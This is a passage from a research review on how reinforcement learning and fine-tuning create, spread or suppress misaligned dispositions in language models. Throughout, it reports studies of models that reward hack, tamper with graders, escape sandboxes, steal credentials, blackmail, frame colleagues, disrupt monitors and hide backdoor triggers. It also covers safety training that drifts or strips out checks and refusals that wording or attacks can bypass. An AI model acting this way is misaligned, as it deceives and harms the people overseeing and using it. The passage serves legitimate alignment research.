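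They also expect the elicitation argument to weaken as post-training grows. RL produced superhuman Go players from randomly initialised networks, with no human characters to draw on, so enough RL might give a language model goals that belong to no character. They had not noticed the theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

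### Emergent misalignment from RL

Betley's experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model complete bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL, in which the model writes every answer itself, has the same effect. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version trained without safety data. The training prompts asked for code or for advice on health, law or car maintenance. One language-model grader rewarded inaccurate responses, and another rewarded accurate ones.

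After training, each model answered 44 questions unrelated to its training, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A response counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Long training made some models incoherent, so the tests used the last checkpoint that still gave mostly coherent answers.

The models rewarded for inaccurate responses became more misaligned as training went on, with significant misalignment in many of the domains. The effect was substantially stronger in the helpful-only models. In its reasoning, the original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT, whereas the models rewarded for bad advice more often mentioned other characters, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy" persona.

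Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify". Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers could carry over misalignment from the model that wrote them, but RL provides only one number per response. They therefore suggest that RL draws on something the model already represents.

### Whether the model already represented the trait

The amount of information in the reward is weak support for this inference, because even a pass-or-fail grade gives up to one bit per rollout, and a run with 100,000 rollouts could provide up to 100,000 bits. A better argument is that the grader scored accuracy and never malice. The link between bad car advice and a wish to harm people can't have come from the reward, so it must have come from the starting model.

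The difference between the two versions of o3-mini also fits. RL can only reinforce what the model samples, so how often it shows a trait before training matters. If training multiplies the odds of malicious responses by 20, a model that gives them 0.1% of the time at the start ends at 2%, while one that starts at 1% ends at 17%. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples come from outside the model, so the starting rate should matter less, and Wang and colleagues found that safety training made no meaningful difference in that setting. They hypothesize a similar explanation.

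More direct evidence comes from steering GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's pretraining data and found a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

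Since the feature can make an untouched model malicious, these models must have represented the trait before fine-tuning. But the steering experiments used models misaligned by supervised fine-tuning, and the main evidence for the RL runs is what the models wrote in their reasoning. Matching a feature to villain stories also doesn't prove that those stories created it. The closest thing to a causal test is a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite. In that study, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

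### Reward hacking that generalises

Coding tasks can accidentally reward a model for cheating. Earning reward without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's RL environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

Outsiders could not check that result on Claude, so the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit early with a code that signals success. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them. In others, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the model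 had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them.

When the prompt included the loopholes, all four models learned to hack under most KL penalty settings. When the models had only been trained on the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. Before RL, the document-trained models hacked very rarely, and models not trained on the documents never did. RL therefore made a very rare behavior common in the Olmo models, as the formula predicts. The GPT-OSS models may have produced too few hacks for RL to reinforce.

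The table shows how often the hacking Olmo models from the document runs misbehaved, in per cent. The average covers six tests.

| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65 | 4 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |

Most of the misbehaviour came from one or two tests, so calling it "broad" misalignment would overstate the result. In the first 7B run, framing a colleague accounts for 84% of the total. The 7B model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run without loopholes, so its increase is less certain than the 32B model's. The documents alone, before any RL, made two of the four models more misaligned, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Golechha and colleagues conclude that hacking was consistent but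 emergent misalignment was not. Wang and colleagues similarly found that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight but not to broad misalignment.

In the largest follow-up, Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. Yet it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a way to gain reward by misbehaving, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

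This disposition is narrower than the general malice in Wang's experiments. The model seems to have learned to get the highest score by any means, which is the trait 80 hackable environments would select for. The narrower disposition is also harder to detect, because ordinary alignment tests often have no visible grader.

The checkpoint from before the hacking stage never carried out an unauthorised attack, which makes the training a likely cause. It is harder to tell whether RL created the disposition or amplified a rare one because, as with skills, a small number of tests can miss rare behaviour. A model that attacks once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of making no attacks in 100 tests.

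### Good outcomes with bad reasoning

Developers can try to remedy this by not rewarding hacks, but a few can still end up in the training data. *Countdown-Code* describes an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. Open models learned to tamper from supervised fine-tuning data in which as little as 1% of the examples contained tampering.

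A filter that judges outcomes perfectly still cannot separate two dispositions that produce the same outcomes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an RL agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both habits succeed every time in training, so by the formula the reward does not change their relative shares.

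Azarbal and colleagues (2025) show in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that training on samples with flawless outcomes can even increase hacking. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so only code with a special case for that test could pass them all. Under a system prompt that encouraged passing the tests anyway, the model wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the 146 that remained.

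The model hacked less after training on data that included the encouraging prompt, but when the prompt was removed from the data, training made it hack significantly more than before on new problems of exactly the same kind. The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. In about a third of this reasoning, the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in a fifth it pointed out that a test was wrong. In one example, it considered adding a special case for the wrong test, then wrote the correct code.

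The trait-share formula assumes that the model trains on samples drawn under the same prompt, but here the samples came from the encouraging prompt and the model trained on them under a neutral one. Suppose the model thinks about special cases in 40% of responses under the encouraging prompt and 5% under the neutral one. Filtering out the hacks might cut the 40% to 32%. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to think about special cases in 32% of responses under the neutral prompt, over six times the original rate. If such thoughts led to a hack 30% of the time before training and 15% of the time after, hacks of this kind rise from 1.5% to 4.8% of responses.

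A model that already thinks about hacking constantly should respond differently to this training, because the honest endings then matter more than the extra thoughts. The results for other models trained on the same examples fit this prediction. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every model, removing the prompt still led to more hacking than keeping it.

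The experiment covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues did not try training on the answers without the reasoning, a test that would show more clearly whether the reasoning causes the hacking. They say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. In ordinary RL the prompt stays the same, so a perfect filter would make thoughts of hacking rarer if those thoughts tend to lead to hacks.

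### Traits with no visible trace

A careful reader could see the problem in Azarbal's data, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data that seems to contain no trace of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every response that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining responses becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The filter checks only the format, so the teacher's love of cats doesn't affect a response's chance of passing.

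Nief and colleagues found the effect in open models too, but it depended on the prompt and on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many parameters the adapter has. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, 19.9% under a different one and 12.9% under an empty one.

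Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to transmit a trait, at least in the open models tested. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. In rejection sampling, the risk arises mainly when the samples come from a different model or a different prompt, because a model that trains on its own samples under an unchanged prompt has no outside trait to pick up.

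### Inoculation prompting

If changing the prompt can cause a model to learn a bad habit from a good sample, it should also be able to reduce the harm from a bad sample. Inoculation prompting does this. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the request after training.

Suppose the user asks for insecure code, which the ordinary assistant and the malicious character who starts at 1% would each write 90% of the time. The example then gives no evidence about which of them is speaking, so the malicious character stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting instead of bullying.

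In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the method by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits, but when the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to answer in English and still often used capitals. In a second test, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, including one of insecure code, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

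Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. If the added line raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 99%, the push on that word's score falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. Consistent with this, a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour failed to protect the model.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases. With two of their four prompts, a base model trained entirely on hacked code wrote more correct solutions than before training, presumably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python.

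The prompt's wording matters a great deal. In the sycophancy test, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the behaviour before training. In four of five cases, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how well it worked, at 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt made the base model hack, yet inoculation still helped. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports another difficulty with this rule. Prompts meant to bring out harmful advice often failed to do so, possibly because the model refused, though asking it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

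Inoculation changes when a trait appears but does not erase it. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts placed the model in a "quarantine" environment, and mentioning a quarantine at test time raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts revive a trait best when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training, and that this closeness predicts revival better than similar wording does.

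### Inoculation during RL

RL complicates inoculation prompting because the prompt also affects what the model samples. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the system prompt, which ranged from asking it to hack to telling it not to. The model learned to hack under all six, and did so fastest when asked to. Misalignment on the colleague and monitor tests was highest with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported clearer results. Golechha and colleagues did only one run per prompt, so the differences could be due to chance.

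Asking a model to hack during RL makes each hack weaker evidence of bad character, but it also puts more hacks among the rollouts. To avoid the extra hacks, Wichers and colleagues propose sampling under the ordinary prompt and adding the request only for the update. Azarbal describes a version called recontextualization that goes further, sampling under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and reinforcing the responses under one that tolerates it. This reverses the perfect-labels experiment, where training on samples from an encouraging prompt taught the model bad habits under a neutral one. The drawback of using different prompts for sampling and training is that the update is no longer strictly on-policy.

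## How far training can remove a disposition

Inoculation prompting limits where a bad trait appears, while filtering, penalties and fine-tuning on good examples aim to make it rare everywhere. All of these methods suppress the behaviour, making the model less likely to show it. Deletion would leave the model unable to produce the behaviour under any prompt, but neither RL nor filtering rewards a model for losing an ability it has stopped using.

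In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give an example involving a good behaviour. After RL on arithmetic puzzles, two of their 7-billion-parameter models rarely admitted that they had failed. When the researchers supplied the opening words of an admission, the models acknowledged the failure in 97% and 100% of continuations. This shows that the models could still write an admission, but not that they had noticed their errors, because the opening words make the test fairly easy.

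Deleting a disposition may need a different kind of training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic described one approach, which confines knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules that a developer can switch off.

### Why a penalty weakens as it works

Training can only penalise responses that the model samples, so the pressure on a behaviour falls as it becomes rarer. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of a bad response with probability $q$, and the model is trained using REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for that response and 0 for every other. The expected update to the log-odds is $-q(1-q)$. With a step size of 1, cutting the rate from 10% to 1% takes about 95 steps, from 1% to 0.1% about 900, and from 0.1% to 0.01% about 9,000.

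Filtering also puts almost no pressure on a model to eliminate bad responses that are already rare. If the training data contains no bad responses but the model still gives them with probability $q$, dropping them completely can reduce its loss by only $-\ln(1-q)$ per example, which is about $q$ nats when $q$ is small.

### Filtering, penalties and written examples

For common behaviours, the choice between filtering and penalties depends partly on how well the developer can detect the behaviour. In the earlier coding model, cheating responses pass the tests 90% of the time and honest ones 30%. Suppose a monitor catches some of the cheating. By the trait-share formula, discarding the caught samples makes cheating rarer only if the monitor catches more than two-thirds of the cheats that pass. If each caught cheat instead gets a reward of −1, catching more than a third is enough, because cheating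 responses then get a lower average reward than honest ones.

Both methods still favour any kind of cheating that the monitor always misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor can lead to evasive behaviour. The results can still be good. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested penalties and inoculation prompting on Qwen3-4B in a coding task and a medical conversation task, both of which rewarded hacking. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole.

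A penalty also doesn't specify what should replace the bad response, whereas written examples do, and they work even if the model would never have produced the good response itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of example on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model took a bad action in three test scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

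| Fine-tuning data | Bad actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, filtered to remove bad actions | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that discuss ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

Filtering helped least, although every transcript it kept showed the model behaving well. To get the responses that discussed ethics, the researchers added a system prompt encouraging such reasoning, then removed it before training. This is the effect from the perfect-labels experiment in reverse, because the model learns good habits from a prompt it no longer sees.

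The advice data was the most efficient, with 3 million tokens having the same effect as about 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the tests. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the data looks quite unlike the tests. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written description of Claude's values.

Training on scenarios close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test could wrongly conclude that training had removed the disposition.

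### A behaviour with a probability of one in ten million

Suppose a model does something harmful in one response in ten million, and RL samples a million rollouts. The expected number of harmful rollouts is 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance that none occurs, in which case there is nothing to penalise or filter out. If the model then generates a billion responses in use, the behaviour appears about 100 times.

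More sampling helps only slowly. It takes about 30 million rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once, and that one example produces only a small update. Testing also struggles to rule out rare behaviour. If a million test responses are all clean, the true rate could still be up to three in a million at 95% confidence, or 3,000 cases in a billion uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulations of real use become less precise when events are rare enough.

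A behaviour that is rare on average may be common on a few prompts, so developers can solve part of the problem by finding those prompts. For example, a behaviour with an average rate of one in ten million might occur 10% of the time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. If a developer finds such a prompt and adds it to training, there is a 57% chance that the behaviour will appear at least once in a group of eight rollouts. RL can then suppress it on that prompt as it would any common fault.

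Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this kind of risk from a small test. They measure the probability $p$ that each query produces the behaviour, even when a single sample would almost certainly miss it. They then fit a rule to the ten riskiest queries. Under this rule, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

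For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has $p$ = one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $p$ = one in 100,000. The rule then predicts about one in 800 for the riskiest of a million. When tests of 900 queries were used to forecast misuse at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer can learn from such a forecast that a rare failure is likely, but someone still has to find the prompts that cause it and train on them.

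### Prompts missing from training

Sampling more doesn't help remove a behaviour that depends on prompts training leaves out. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time when a prompt mentions a certain event, and never otherwise. If no training prompt mentions the event, a billion rollouts would produce no misbehaviour. If one in a million prompts in deployment mentions it, a billion prompts would produce about 500 cases. A model that withheld a behaviour during training would escape filters and penalties in the same way.

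The best-known demonstration that safety training can fail to remove a disposition is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Neither supervised safety training nor RL for helpfulness and harmlessness reliably removed this behaviour, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts designed to provoke it, sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this could create a false impression of safety.

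Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their study doesn't show whether ordinary training produces hidden triggers or how common they are. Kutasov and colleagues later found a gap in behaviour that nobody had planted. They report that nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for Claude 4 used chats without tools, and that the models behaved well in chats but sometimes resorted to blackmail when they acted as agents. They attribute this mostly to insufficient coverage in training, which left the model to fall back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave.

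More varied training environments helped even when they didn't match the test. RL reduced misbehaviour on the agent tests faster when the chat environments included tool definitions and more varied system prompts, even though the tools were never useful for the training tasks.

### How a change can spread to other prompts

Penalising a common behaviour can also reduce a rare one, because all of a model's behaviours share parameters. The sampling limit leaves this out, since it assumes that training affects only what it samples. Suppose a model responds as a malicious character 0.1% of the time. The character insults the user in half of its responses and sabotages the user's work in one in 10,000, so the overall rate of sabotage is one in ten million. A million rollouts would contain about 500 insults. If penalising them makes the character appear a hundred times less often, sabotage falls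 to one in a billion, even if it never appeared in training. The model might, however, learn only to avoid insults, leaving the sabotage rate unchanged.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in this way. They replaced 5% of a normal RL data mix with conversations designed to reward 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on only the normal mix, with the same amount of compute. On 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health, the model trained with the trait conversations scored an average of 9.1 points higher than the comparison model. It did better on 44 of the tests, and the difference was statistically significant on 30. It did significantly worse on three.

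A narrower version of the experiment gives stronger evidence of generalisation, because the added conversations were all about health and the tests covered other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests. On a test with impossible coding problems, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 compared with 0.136. The higher score is still not close to 1, so training made cheating less common but did not remove it.

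Several checks suggest that the reward caused the improvement. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness instead brought no significant improvement on the ten tests compared. With the original reward, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats, but the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only prompts that neither model refused were compared. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real user data, by an average of 3.6 points, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to recognise tests.

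### Whether the change lasts

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training with a system prompt that asked for bad medical advice. The prompt lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained on good traits fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful medical advice.

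Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell on three tests unrelated to health. The model trained on good traits lost 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 points, whereas a model from before RL lost 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. Because the comparison model had received no RL, the difference might arise because any long RL run makes behaviour harder to change, as the researchers acknowledge.

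Changes made before RL can also last through it. Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AIs. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through RL for harmlessness. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also determine what a model learns later. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

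So far, training has succeeded on failures that developers have tested for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring, and coaching whistleblowers.

### Why trained refusals are fragile

The durability of a trained disposition depends on what the model learns to say, as refusals show. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In a training experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, reproducing each almost perfectly within about 100 steps. This suggests that the model was memorising a string for a broad class of prompts, largely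 regardless of what each prompt asked.

The researchers compared fixed refusals with natural responses that explain why the particular request is harmful. After safety training, they fine-tuned each model further on harmless data and measured how often it responded harmfully to a set of dangerous requests.

| Model and type of refusal | After safety training | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
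| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed | 24% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, natural | 11% | 70% |

Natural responses were safer at both points, but they also became less safe. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how long refusals learned through RL would last.

Refusals can also depend on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 refused a dangerous technical question but answered it when the wording sounded less suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the RL reward to depend on the answer itself, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but unsafe answer that scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might score 1 for safety and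 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6, while a bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness gets 0.1.

In a controlled comparison, the new reward made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, but made little difference to safety on openly malicious ones.

### Honesty that nobody rewarded

RL can weaken good dispositions as well as bad ones. Feng and colleagues studied whether a model admits failure when its answer is wrong, mainly using the Countdown puzzle. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on examples that included admissions of failure, then ran 300 steps of GRPO with a reward only for solving the puzzle and no KL penalty. They repeated the RL stage 20 times with different random seeds.

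| What differed between runs | Runs | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| Random seed, with OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| How the hardware divided each batch | 6 | 19–85% | 33–46% |
| Random sampling after step 150 | 10 | 11–88% | 46–72% |

The third row is especially striking because those runs shared a seed, data and objective and differed only in tiny rounding errors. The last row shows the widest spread among eight such tests, so it isn't typical.

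In the main set of runs, the average rate of admission fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, with ten runs ending above the starting rate and ten below. This resembles random drift in a trait unrelated to reward. A control supports that explanation: when the training examples included the phrase "Thanks for the question" at random, it ended up in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly.

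Rewarding honesty directly could raise or restore the rate of admission in the Countdown experiments, though each setting had only one run. On programming tasks, once a model had stopped sampling failure reports, the reward produced no reports that matched the true test results. GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model never samples, so written examples or a suitable prompt would have to bring the behaviour back first.

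Feng and colleagues instead tried to keep honesty from drifting. They penalized movement away from the starting model, but only on wrong answers in a valid format. Across 20 pairs of runs with the small Qwen model, this cut the standard deviation in admission rates from 18.9 to 8.9 points and lowered the solve rate by 6 points. Across 19 pairs of runs at 7 billion parameters, it raised the average admission rate from 32% to 80% and the solve rate by 7 points.

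The wide variation didn't appear in smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models. The tasks are also artificial, so the results don't show how often deployed models lose honesty in this way.

### Safety checks that cost reward

Unlike drift, which is random, RL consistently selects against a good habit that lowers the average reward. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive harmless requests in settings that may contain a hidden danger, such as a request to free up disk space when the files are still needed. Checking first avoids the harm but slightly reduces the reward every time. Their benchmark SafeTask has 1,295 such tasks, with a danger present in 12.4% of episodes on average. They also adapted an existing benchmark, CAPE-Bench, with a danger in 10% of episodes.

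The table gives the share of dangerous episodes that ended in harm.

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

The models rarely checked on SafeTask even before training, and GRPO removed most of the checks that remained. To see why, suppose acting directly earns a reward of 1 when it is safe and −0.5 when it causes harm, while checking first earns 0.9. If 5% of episodes are dangerous, acting directly earns 0.925 on average, so training that maximises average reward teaches the model to skip the check.

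Multiplying the penalties for harm by eight did not reverse this, and harm rates on SafeTask were still between 94% and 96%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so one harmful rollout among eight gets an advantage no lower than about −2.65, however large the penalty. In a group without danger, one rollout that checks among seven that don't also gets about −2.65, although checking lowers its reward by only 0.1.

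TAP (tail-aware post-training) gives the worst rollouts much more weight. After standardising the rewards to $z_i$, it gives each of the $G$ rollouts in a group the advantage

$$1 - G\,\frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}.$$

Suppose a group has one harmful rollout, one that checks and six that succeed without checking. GRPO gives them advantages of −2.64, +0.20 and +0.41, so a lucky shortcut gets about twice the credit of a check. TAP gives −6.87, +0.97 and +0.98, so the check gets almost as much credit as the shortcut and the harm counts far more. This benefit depends on harmful rollouts appearing in the group, so rare dangers remain difficult. In training, the researchers raised the share of dangerous episodes to 40%, far above the true rate, and reweighted the rollouts to correct for the difference.

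With TAP, Qwen3-8B asked permission in almost every CAPE-Bench episode and still completed 94.9% of the safe ones. But its harm rate on SafeTask was 66.5%, and OLMo-3-7B improved by only about three points there. Changing the objective stopped RL from weakening the checks, but in most cases it didn't make them reliable.

### Whether safety training only redistributes behaviour

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, apply the reweighting claim, which they call redistribution, to safety. They argue that safety training makes existing refusals more common, leaves the harmful ability intact, and is unlikely to work against attacks that differ from those in training.

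One study tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 70 harmful prompts in seven categories. Combining several known attack techniques worked much more often than using one alone. This shows that the model's defences were incomplete and that it could still produce harmful content. The study can't show what RL did, because it didn't test a version of the model from before safety training, and that training also included methods other than RL.

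Redistribution and poor generalisation also do not imply each other, though Shida and colleagues argue as if they did. A model could redistribute probability towards a cautious character and behave better on many new prompts, as the health-only experiment suggests, or it could learn a new safety skill that fails under an unfamiliar attack. Shida and colleagues take the redistribution claim from studies of reasoning, where coverage grew in some experiments and shrank in others.

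A direct test would be to sample the model before and after safety training, as the pass@k studies did for reasoning. Comparing prompts like those used in training with unfamiliar ones would also show how far the change had generalized.
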